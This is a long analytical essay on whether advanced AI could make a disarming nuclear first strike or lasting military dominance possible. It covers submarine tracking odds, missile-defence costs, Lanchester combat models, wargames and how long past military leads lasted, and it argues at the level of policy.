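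Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale believes the Americans could follow almost all of them. Winter-Levy, who relies on research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, thinks the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. He argues that the US advantage lasted only while the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

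### The certainty problem

Tracking most of the submarines is of little use if one that escapes can destroy dozens of cities. If an attacker finds each submarine independently with probability p, it finds all n of them with probability pⁿ. For ten submarines at sea,

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If a tracking system has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives, carrying as many as 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's estimate. Even at 99 per cent, the attacker faces a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. To be 99 per cent sure of finding all ten, the system would need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one.

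The defender can change these odds without new technology by keeping more submarines at sea. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of detecting each submarine, at least one of three survives 14 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten survives 40 per cent of the time.

Real failures may not be independent. If a single trick hides every submarine, the attacker finds either all ten or none. With a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine, it would then find the whole fleet 95 per cent of the time, rather than 60 per cent, but the whole fleet would survive the other 5 per cent of the time. The attacker must also destroy the silos, destroy the trucks and prevent a launch before its weapons arrive. If it has a 90 per cent chance of finding all the submarines and a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each of these three further tasks, its chance of complete success is about 77 per cent.

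All of these percentages would be guesses, because nobody can rehearse a first strike. A navy can practise following one submarine, but it can't practise sinking every one of them while other forces hit hundreds of silos. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To order a strike, he would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, because a mistake could expose his own country to nuclear retaliation.

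### Trucks, silos and orders to launch

Missile trucks are easier to find than submarines. Satellites can already photograph them, and AI is well suited to sorting through the pictures, which are too many for analysts to look at. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides good pictures for training a model. Lalwani lists simple countermeasures, such as nets over roads, fake launchers, and driving at night or under cloud. Horowitz points out that knowing where a truck is now is not enough to hit it, because it will move while the attacking weapon is on its way. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres half an hour later.

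Pimpale thinks destroying the trucks is the part of a first strike most likely to succeed. In his scenario, once satellites can watch the trucks continuously, the defender spends weeks or months covering remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and cloth. The attacker then builds satellites that detect exhaust fumes, and the defender seals the tunnels or switches to electric trucks. By then the trucks can no longer use ordinary roads cheaply, which was their main advantage. (The United States considered similar schemes for its MX missile in the 1980s and gave them up.) But Pimpale thinks many trucks in such tunnels would survive a mass attack, so the defender would keep its ability to retaliate, but at great expense.

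AI can help militaries hide their forces as well as find an enemy's. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks it could improve military deception enough to act as a "fog of war machine". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's fear that superintelligence would make a disarming strike possible. If Geist is right, nuclear deterrence could hold because better AI would make both sides less sure of what they were seeing.

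Accuracy matters most for silos. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found in 2017 that missiles had become far more accurate since the Cold War. A more accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead, which produces less fallout. Pimpale cites a 1986 estimate that an attack on American silos with half-megaton bombs would kill between 100,000 and 200,000 people at once and between 2.2 and 14.9 million through fallout. With very accurate, very small warheads, he estimates tens of thousands of deaths, which he thinks some governments would accept. The lower death toll could weaken one of the strongest reasons for restraint, and achieving it doesn't require an especially large lead in AI.

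Lieber and Press argued in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they repeated the warning seventeen years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Their case is strongest for fixed targets, since missile accuracy does not help find submarines. In 1983, a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

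An attacker might instead stop the enemy's leaders from ordering a launch. The American system for warning of attacks and passing on orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some states have bunkers 700 metres underground, which a nuclear bomb could not destroy even if AI found their exact location. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help, and the hardest to assess. He expects it at best to delay a response while other weapons strike. The attacker would have to stay undetected in the enemy's networks for a long time, and could not test its software there because a test might look like the start of a war. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are old, simple machines not connected to a network.

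Disabling a country's nuclear command might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered their commanders to fire. The commanders open the letters if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not answer, it would give local commanders the authority to launch, though Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked.

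### What a missile shield would cost

Pimpale accepts that finding and hacking would not stop every weapon. His plan therefore depends on missile defence to stop the rest, and his argument for missile defence is mostly about cost.

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on a weapon. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The shield builder must then spend $10 for every dollar spent on missiles, so the missile builder wins an arms race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the shield builder would need to spend only ten cents for every dollar spent on missiles.

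That example requires a hundredfold cut in cost, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut for the mid-2030s. This would bring the interceptor to $1 million, which would only make the two sides' costs equal. Pimpale also gives the interceptors that now protect the United States a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 per cent, but quadruples the cost.

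| Price of one interceptor | Defence cost per $1 of missiles, one interceptor each | Defence cost per $1 of missiles, four interceptors each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $40 |
| $1 million (tenfold cut) | $1 | $4 |
| $100,000 (hundredfold cut) | $0.10 | $0.40 |

Missiles with several warheads make defense harder, and so do decoys, which Winter-Levy says are often much cheaper than interceptors. Putting many small interceptors on one rocket would help the defender.

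How far AI could cut launch prices depends on how much of the spending goes on intellectual work. In the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, Pimpale found that research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales took 21 or 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on building and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of building and launching to fall by between two thirds and four fifths, and much of that cost is for welders, technicians, materials and components. AI would not make all the research free either, because some of the research budget goes on fuel, hardware and test sites.

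Pimpale replies that making components takes a lot of hidden brainwork. A star tracker, a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The rest pays for design and testing, spread over very few units. He expects even larger savings on military equipment, because it involves more paperwork and needs staff with security clearances. His argument is persuasive for small electronic parts that companies make in low numbers, but less so for propellant or concrete.

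An American ground-based interceptor cost $70 million in 2011. In his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that AI-assisted engineering could bring that down to $3 million. But he also thinks a company like SpaceX could build it for a quarter of the old price without AI. AI would then reduce the price roughly sixfold, and the rest of the saving would come from better management, which a rival could copy.

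Each interceptor also needs a silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. Pimpale doesn't expect AI to reduce that cost much. The combined cost of an interceptor and its silo would fall from $91 million to $24 million, just under a fourfold cut. The cut would be larger if several interceptors shared a site, as he suggests.

Even so, a shield against a few surviving weapons might be affordable. Suppose one submarine with 100 warheads escapes. To have at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 100, the defence needs about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, the defence needs nine per warhead, or 900 altogether. The United States has 44. At $24 million each, 900 would cost about $22 billion, which is small compared with an annual American defence budget of more than $800 billion. This estimate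 assumes that interceptors fail independently and that no warhead is accompanied by decoys. If every warhead came with nine convincing decoys, the defence would need 9,000 interceptors, and a fault shared by all the interceptors could let every warhead through.

Pimpale would add a layer of interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are burning, before they release warheads and decoys. He estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. At today's price of about $1,600 per kilogram, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. He assumes reusable rockets will bring the price down to $100 per kilogram, so more than half of the total saving comes from cheaper rockets and doesn't depend on a lead in AI. The estimate covers building the network only once, but satellites in low orbits need replacing after some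 years.

Pimpale acknowledges that the space layer has a serious weakness, because an interceptor in orbit is useful only if it is near the launch. He estimates that it takes 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired in quick succession from the same place. At his prices, each additional missile in such a salvo would cost the shield builder another $2 billion. Almost any missile costs far less than that, so the cost-exchange ratio would still strongly favour retaliation by a submarine that fires its missiles one after another. Pimpale would use the ground-based interceptors against missiles that got past the space layer, and he considers a shield against an intact arsenal implausible.

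Winter-Levy is much more pessimistic about cost. He mentions that Americans have discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is about 175 times Pimpale's figure for the space layer. The systems differ, but such a large gap suggests that nobody can yet price a shield confidently.

Money is not the only constraint. AI can speed up design, but tests still take time. If a fraction s of a programme's time goes on steps that AI cannot speed up, and AI does the rest k times faster, the whole programme becomes

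1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which Pimpale cites as a limit on AI research. If tests and construction take a fifth of the time, even instant design makes the programme only five times faster. Mass production also relies on know-how that workers rarely write down, and Pimpale names this as the largest technical uncertainty in his plan. He allows three to five years for construction.

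### Settling for less than certainty

A leader might attack, or threaten to, without being sure of destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on this. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable.

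How much damage a country would accept is a political judgement that better AI would not settle. Pimpale thinks that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may tolerate more. If he is right, a country leading in AI could coerce its rivals with less than a perfect first-strike capability. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani point to other reasons for holding back. Leaders have a clearer idea of what nuclear war would look like than of what losing an AI race would mean. American leaders also held back during their early nuclear monopoly, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate a first strike.

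The leader might not need to attack. Pimpale describes a state that builds its satellites and interceptors openly, so that its rival gives in without a fight. The rival would have to believe that an untested system would work, and could refuse to give in if it had doubts. It might also give in to a system that would have failed. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. That confidence could fall well before anyone could disarm the state.

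Horowitz expects that the more certain states are that they can retaliate, the less reason they will have to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, such as automating early warning. States that feel vulnerable, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted. He thinks the danger is greatest early on, when people trust a new technology too much and might take chances in a crisis because they overestimate what their surveillance can detect. He acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence on any of this yet, because armed forces have hardly begun to use modern AI for nuclear tasks.

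### Whether the advantage would last

If a state did find a way to prevent retaliation, its rivals would try to restore their ability to retaliate. They could build more missiles, submarines and trucks, keep more of them on alert, or add decoys. The Soviet Union expanded its arsenal when the United States worked on missile defences. Pimpale expects such measures to work only in the short term, because a leader with better AI could defeat each new weapon for less than its rival spent building it. Earlier arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive, and he fears that this one would become steadily cheaper for the leader.

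Winter-Levy's figures support his argument better for some weapons than for others. A new silo costs $21 million, most of it for work that AI cannot make cheaper, so an attacker with $3 million missiles could probably afford to keep up with new silos. Nets over roads, dummy trucks and additional missiles on one submarine are more promising for the defender. As he says, many of these measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

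States could also deliver nuclear weapons in ways that even a perfect missile shield would not stop, such as by undersea drone or by hiding them in the enemy's country in advance. Goldstein and Salib mention more desperate measures. A threatened government could let lower-ranking officers launch, set its weapons to fire automatically, or threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile and damage the global climate. These measures might preserve deterrence, but with a much higher risk of accidental nuclear war.

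Much depends on whether the attacker gains its advantage faster than others can adapt. Winter-Levy thinks AI that gets more out of intelligence a state already collects could open a dangerous gap, because rivals might not notice the improvement. A missile shield is much harder to hide. If Pimpale is right that a first strike needs a shield to intercept the surviving missiles, the attacker has to spend three to five years building it where rivals can see it. A rival only four months behind in AI would have comparable design tools long before the shield was finished.

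Very rapid progress in AI could change this, and all of these authors treat it as a serious uncertainty. Horowitz says the argument that tracking would fail depends on assumptions about batteries, communications and weapon speed as well as AI, and that the risk grows if these advance faster than most experts expect. Winter-Levy thinks that even then governments would need time to test the new systems, rewrite their plans and convince themselves that the attack would work.

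A leader that overcame these obstacles would have a period of uncertain length in which its rivals could not retaliate. If it left them alone, they would keep looking for a way to strike back, and it would have to defeat every new attempt for as long as it wanted to stay dominant. To make its advantage permanent, it would have to disarm them during that period and then stop them from rearming. Inspections would have to continue indefinitely, because the rivals would still know how to build nuclear weapons, and the first ones contained no computers.

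## What combat models and wargames say about better AI

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival, but states can still fight over many other things. Goldstein and Salib expect the side with far better AI to win those conflicts. No two great powers with unequal AI have fought each other yet, so planners test that expectation with equations and wargames.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit organisation that Eric Schmidt chairs, is confident that AI will decide battles. Its military strategy, *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025), recommends that the US armed forces combine sensors, AI and autonomous weapons in one largely automated system. The AI would spot an opportunity within seconds and send swarms of cheap machines to exploit it. In an opening letter, Schmidt and the project's president, Ylli Bajraktari, predict that this system would fight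 "at a tempo no human-centric adversary can possibly match". They also think modern sensors leave armies with "no place to hide".

Their prediction is about a fight against an army that still relies on people to make its decisions. It doesn't cover who would win if both armies were automated, and they accept that many innovations no longer bring lasting advantages. They are therefore describing an advantage in battle that its holder would have to keep renewing.

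Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, think armies should aim for "analytic superiority" instead of racing for the best model. A force has this if it collects data, builds models and gets them into its weapons and headquarters better than the enemy does, while disrupting the enemy's attempts to do the same. In their view, a working model in the field is always more useful than a better one in the laboratory. In the Second World War, for example, British fighter controllers used a simple geometrical rule to steer their aircraft towards German bombers, which raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when they knew the bombers' altitude. Grossman and Goldman criticise Hegseth's strategy for concentrating on the latest frontier models without deciding which uses of AI matter most.

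They also describe a lasting lead in business. Google developed its own software for handling enormous amounts of data, and by the time competitors had an open-source equivalent, Google had moved on to the next generation. But a wartime enemy would also try to sabotage the leader's computers.

### How much numbers count

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality combine when every unit can aim at any enemy. Suppose Blue has B aircraft that each destroy enemies at rate b, and Red has R aircraft that each do so at rate r. Their losses follow

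dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

These equations keep bB² − rR² constant throughout the battle. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins if both fight to the end. Numbers are squared because a side with twice as many aircraft fires twice as many shots, and the enemy has to destroy twice as many aircraft to defeat it.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this square law to AI in January 2026. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) and six co-authors compare 300 excellent autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, with 950 of those cheaper drones:

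Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 of them left.

In the calculation above, one jet kills nine times as fast as one drone, but the drones lose 646 aircraft and the jets lose 300, or about two drones per jet. ScienceBlog's article about the study, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, instead describes the jets as killing nine enemies for every jet lost, a ratio at which the jets would win.

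RAND uses an example from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs could match it, because the model squares the number of aircraft. The researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the best anyone can do against a sophisticated rival. Much of their argument depends on that limit, and a single example from 1945 is weak evidence for it. If very advanced AI gave the leader an edge of 100 to one, the rival would need ten times as many aircraft.

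Cheap robots make it easier to field the larger force. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At those prices, 950 robots would cost about a third less than 300 crewed jets. For the same money, a state could buy 4.7 robots per jet, and under the square law the robots would win as long as each jet was less than 22 times as lethal as a robot.

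Under the square law, software that doubles the lethality of every aircraft is worth as much as having 41 per cent more aircraft, and the leader in AI can copy it to the whole fleet at almost no cost. But a rival with the old software and 50 per cent more aircraft would still win. Better software therefore gives a lasting advantage only if the leader's factories can roughly keep up with the rival's, and those factories need materials, workers and electricity.

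### Where the square law fails

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) distinguishes several versions of Lanchester's law. The square law suits direct fire, in which units aim at enemies they can see. Linear laws suit ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, such as artillery shelling an area. Under a linear law, strength is quality times the number of units, which gives the jets 2,700 and the drones 950.

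The square law also assumes that all 950 drones can fight at once. If they arrive in three equal waves, the jets can destroy each wave before the next arrives, and most of the jets can survive. A leader in AI might manage to fight the drones in waves by spotting them early and choosing where to meet them. It might also find some on the ground, and destroying a tenth of the 950 before take-off would reverse the result.

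| Change to RAND's example | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Drones | 304 |
| Each jet is 12 times as lethal as a drone | Jets | 122 |
| Drones arrive in three equal waves | Jets | 238 |
| Jets destroy 10 per cent of the drones on the ground | Jets | 94 |
| Linear law replaces the square law | Jets | 194 |

Other changes would help the drones. For instance, jets usually need runways and hangars, which Schmidt and Bajraktari think nobody can hide any more.

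According to ScienceBlog, the swarm wins "every time", but that is only because the equations leave out chance. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* contrasts this certainty with the unpredictable results of real battles. The basic model also has no reinforcements, so it describes a single battle between the forces present. In a longer war, how quickly each side replaced its losses could matter more than the numbers it started with.

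### Searching and hiding

The RAND study examines how warfare between rivals of similar strength would change if AI removed the limits of human intelligence. It covers four contests: quality against quantity, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyberattack against cyber defence. The researchers expect the "fog of war", the uncertainty about where enemies are and what they are doing, to persist and perhaps increase even with such capable AI.

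One reason is that matching sensor reports is mathematically hard. To find targets, an army combines reports from many sensors and has to work out which ones refer to the same object. If three sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, there are (10!)² ways to match up their reports, or about 13 trillion. If the enemy adds ten decoys, there are (20!)² ways, or about 6 × 10³⁶. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every large NP-hard problem quickly, and most experts believe none exists.

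This barrier is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. Trucks a kilometre apart on an empty road are easy to match, however many combinations are possible. But an army can deliberately create hard cases, for example by crowding decoys and real vehicles together.

A more basic limit is that AI cannot analyse information that its sensors did not collect. Suppose ten real missile launchers stand among 190 decoys, and the attacker's AI classifies 95 per cent of each correctly. On average it will pick out 9.5 launchers and 9.5 decoys, so half the attacker's missiles will hit decoys. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time will pick out 9.9 launchers and only 1.9 decoys, but the defender can bring the share of missiles that hit decoys back to half by deploying 990 decoys. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a decoy costs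 compared with the missile it attracts. If the decoys look the same as launchers to every available sensor, better AI won't help the attacker tell them apart.

AI can also plan the deception. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that misdirection technologies seemed to be winning against detection technologies. Geist also co-wrote the RAND study, which develops his idea of "fog of war machines". This software would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite can observe them. It would sometimes let the enemy see real units if that added to the confusion. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, whereas software could run deceptions continuously.

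The attacker could train an AI to recognise fakes, but the AI would need genuine signals for comparison. Geist and Blumenthal suggest in War on the Rocks that an army could add false signs of forgery to its genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy rarely gets a clean example. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China is already training its troops in "counter-AI warfare". The troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed an opponent's AI junk data. They also practise noticing when their own AI is wrong.

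This contradicts Schmidt and Bajraktari less than it seems to. Their examples of things nobody can hide are aircraft carriers, runways, hangars and columns of tanks, most of which are huge and expensive to imitate. A small launcher on a truck is easier to imitate. The side with better AI would probably be better at searching and hiding, but its rival could still protect many small weapons with much simpler AI, or with none.

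### Central command and cyberattacks

Even if AI can out-think any general, the RAND researchers expect armies to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect armies to let one central system run the whole battle or to leave every decision to autonomous swarms. Headquarters and frontline units each know things the other doesn't, so they would still need to divide the work even if AI improved reasoning at both levels. Jamming would make this division more important by cutting communication between them.

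*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that an advantage in decision-making depends on how well people and machines work together, and that a reliable model alone won't provide it. If Pfaff is right, a rival could steal the model and still lack the trained teams that make it useful. The leading country would also get less from its model if its own teams were untrained.

RAND's researchers are fairly optimistic about cyber defence. An attacker currently needs to find only one useful flaw, while the defender has to protect millions of lines of code. AI could remove many flaws before anyone installs the software. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding any particular flaw, its chance of finding at least one is 99 per cent when the software has 100 flaws, 40 per cent when it has ten and 5 per cent when it has one. Removing flaws therefore helps the defender little at first and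 a lot once few remain. But attackers can also target the AI that guards a network, and one that takes control of it may get access to everything.

Defenders might not need the best AI to find flaws in their software. Grossman and Goldman cite a company blog post reporting that small, specialised models found some of the same flaws as Mythos, the frontier model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026. The reported overlap is only partial, so the side with the better AI could still find flaws that its rival misses. Old software will also remain in use for years while armies replace it.

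### Whether faster decisions win wars

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* compares the side with AI to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's, an advantage that would let anyone win. (Scale AI sells AI to the armed forces, so it has an interest in the argument.) The comparison leaves out the time it takes forces to move, since an armoured brigade has to drive to its new position. If planning a counterattack takes one hour and getting into position takes five, an AI that plans instantly shortens the operation from six hours to five. Faster decisions matter much more in missile defence or a cyberattack, where the action itself can take seconds.

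Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that superior intelligence or speed would bring easy victories, even with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. His argument about intelligence comes from game theory. Suppose an attacker can come from the north or the south, and the defender can block only one route. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, and being cleverer doesn't improve those odds. Weisiger's historical example is the German invasion of France in 1940, which depended on the French and British failing to realise in time that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. If they had moved their troops there, they could have surrounded the German army. He thinks an AI might identify the best gamble available but could not remove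 the risk.

The coin flip protects the defender only as long as the result stays secret. If the attacker sees the defender's troops going north, it will go south, so better surveillance can give the attacker an advantage that better reasoning cannot. An AI planner can also make its own side's plans easier to predict. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* lists predictable results among the problems that planners need to avoid, and a rival with a stolen copy of the model might be able to predict what it will recommend.

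Small advantages can add up too. The best poker programs lose many hands but beat professional players over thousands of them. A war contains thousands of small engagements, so an AI that did slightly better in each could win steadily without any brilliant move. A disarming nuclear strike has to succeed the first time, so small advantages can't add up in the same way.

Weisiger accepts that drone swarms controlled by very fast AI might overwhelm local defences that now stop most attacks. He expects enemies to respond with jammers and nets, as both sides have in Ukraine, and to concentrate their fire on whatever is beating them. The leading side would then have to replace its best weapons constantly, and how fast it could do so would limit its advantage. He thinks AI will widen the gap between armies that use it well and those that don't. But he thinks a modern army without AGI would be less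 far behind, because simpler AI provides much of the benefit of speed.

He also expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. Lyons and colleagues also say today's battlefields mostly favour the defender. A state that wants to impose its will by force usually has to attack, so AI could strengthen every army while making conquest harder.

### Wargames with AI

In a wargame, people play the commanders, which brings in surprise and misjudgement that Lanchester's equations leave out. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to a fight between small American and Russian ground units. Participants played it once as a baseline and once with robotic combat vehicles and AI that improved battlefield awareness. The rules allowed countermeasures such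 as jamming.

Radio-controlled vehicles did badly because they were weaker than crewed and fully autonomous vehicles in ways the enemy could easily exploit. Players used robots as armed scouts and often as bait. Two games cannot show how much AI improves the chance of winning, especially since the designers had to decide what the AI could do. But the players themselves came up with using robots as bait, which suggests that part of a robot's value is that its owner can accept losing it.

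The Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, used wargames to study a war with China. According to an opinion column in the Western Standard, large numbers of autonomous aircraft flying alongside crewed ones made the Chinese side use up many of its missiles. This result supports RAND's argument for quantity, but it doesn't show what happens when one side's AI is much better than the other's.

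Some recent work does feature unequal forces. *Offset-X Evolved*, which drew on a series of tabletop exercises, includes a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027 that the United States loses. China uses drone swarms, satellites and uncrewed vessels to weaken long-standing American advantages, while the American armed forces have the same shortcomings that American experts had long criticised in Taiwan's. The story is meant as a warning, and its outcome depends on what its writers chose to include.

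Grossman and Goldman imagine a contest in which Blue uses the latest frontier models to advise commanders and organise supplies for a distant war. Red puts small, "good enough" models on mobile phones that connect directly to one another, and uses them to gain an overwhelming analytic advantage in the first 24 hours. They don't say who would win, and they want the American armed forces to wargame the scenario. Red's phones would still work if an attack cut the connection to distant data centres, which Blue's frontier models might need.

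*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that comparatively little rigorous research has examined AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China.

### Models built on sand

Defence analysts have criticised their own models for half a century. Stockfisch's *Models, Data, and War* (1975) questioned the quality of the information the Pentagon got from models of conventional war. In 1980 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, warned in a report of the same title that an analysis can look scientific without meeting the standards of science. It wanted every study to state its assumptions and limits. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical battles, discusses the same weakness as the "base of sand" problem, meaning that elaborate models rest on very little knowledge of how real combat works.

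AI creates further gaps in combat models. Compton (2026), in *Emerging Warfare Dynamics in the Algorithmic Age*, expects AI to shift attacks from tanks and aircraft to critical points throughout a society. A model that counts only aircraft would leave out an attack on the power station that supplies the aircraft factory.

These models can show how much someone has to assume to predict dominance. In RAND's example, the jets win if they are just over ten times as lethal as the drones, if they can fight the drones in separate waves, or if they find a tenth of the drones on the ground. Each assumption is a claim about what better AI could achieve against an enemy trying to prevent it, and we cannot use Lanchester's equations to determine whether any of them is true.

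## How long past military leads lasted and how large the AI lead is now

Earlier military leads are a better guide to how long an AI lead would last than combat equations, which can't predict it. Historians know roughly when each lead began, what ended it and what its holder did with it.

| Lead | Dates | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly | 1945–1949 | 4 years | Soviet bomb, with help from spies |
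| British all-big-gun battleship | 1906–1909 | Just under 3 years | German ships of the same type |
| American stealth aircraft | 1983–2017 | 34 years | Chinese stealth fighter |
| American precision weapons | 1972–about 2015 | About 40 years | Cheap guidance and commercial electronics |
| British naval supremacy | 1805–1922 | 117 years | Faster industrial growth elsewhere |

### What the leaders gained and how they lost it

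Soviet scientists closely copied the American plutonium bomb, using details from spies. A few weeks before they tested it, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, so the United States did not know how short its lead was. Its monopoly also did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, when it had about fifty bombs, and it responded with an airlift. American nuclear superiority outlasted the monopoly but did not deter small wars or help to win them. *Ghost in the Machine*, a historical essay on unmanned warfare, calls President Eisenhower's investment in that superiority "useful in diplomacy but useless on the battlefield".

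HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, carried ten heavy guns where older battleships usually had four. Germany had a comparable ship within three years. The new design also made Britain's own large fleet of older battleships less valuable, so Britain had to rebuild much of its lead. It built faster than Germany, and in 1914 it had about three of the new battleships for every two German ones. A breakthrough that made all older AI obsolete could similarly erase some of the current leader's accumulated advantage.

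Rivals took much longer to match stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect. Michael Horowitz explains why in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. Stealth is very expensive and complicated, and it has no civilian customers, so armed forces have to pay for all the research. The Soviet Union worked on it too, but the Americans made the breakthroughs. Although Serbian forces shot down an American stealth aircraft in 1999 with a Soviet missile system from the 1960s, no rival had a stealth fighter in service for another 18 years.

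Precision weapons helped the United States and its allies defeat Iraq's army within weeks in 1991, but they helped the United States much less in the long guerrilla wars that followed in Afghanistan and Iraq. Guidance then became cheap, and the United States lost its lead. Horowitz describes the Houthis, a militant group in Yemen, firing drones that cost about $20,000 at American warships, which shot them down with missiles that cost $2 million, about 100 times as much.

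Britain's lead at sea lasted longest, probably because it did not depend on any one invention. In 1859 France launched the first ocean-going armoured battleship, which threatened to make Britain's wooden fleet obsolete. Britain launched an iron-hulled ship a year later and soon had more armoured ships than France, because it had more shipyards, ironworks and money. Its navy could protect trade, blockade enemies and force China to accept British terms in the Opium War of 1839–42, but it could not decide wars on the European continent without allies or stop Prussia from unifying Germany.

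Growth in other countries ended British supremacy. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23 per cent in 1880 to 14 per cent in 1913, while the American share rose from 15 to 32 per cent. In 1922 Britain, deep in debt after the First World War, signed a treaty that allowed the United States a battle fleet of equal size.

The AI equivalent of the shipyards is the capacity to make chips, build data centres and supply them with electricity. A state with far more of this capacity could fall behind in models for a while and then recover, as Britain did after 1859. It would still be vulnerable to a rival whose capacity grew faster than its own.

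### Why some leads are harder to copy than others

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive and armies have to reorganise to use it, so the first user keeps its advantage for longer. Cheap innovations with a civilian market spread fast. He emphasised what he called organisational capital, the ability of an armed force to change in time. Britain, for example, invented the aircraft carrier but used it mainly to spot targets for its battleships. Prussia defeated France in 1870 with railways, rifles and telegraphs, none of which it had invented.

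CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about the Pacific war. The American and Japanese navies both had up-to-date carriers and aircraft, and it credits the American advantage to better ways of organising and using them. (American shipyards also built far more carriers than Japanese ones, so organisation can only be part of the explanation.)

Horowitz applies this reasoning to AI in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations. The commercial rewards are larger than anything armies can offer, so many companies will keep investing and overtaking one another. He thinks a single breakthrough is unlikely to put one country ahead for good, and he expects adoption to decide who benefits. But some of his reasoning suggests that a lead could last. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, so a state without large AI companies may be unable to build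 one and will depend on what others release.

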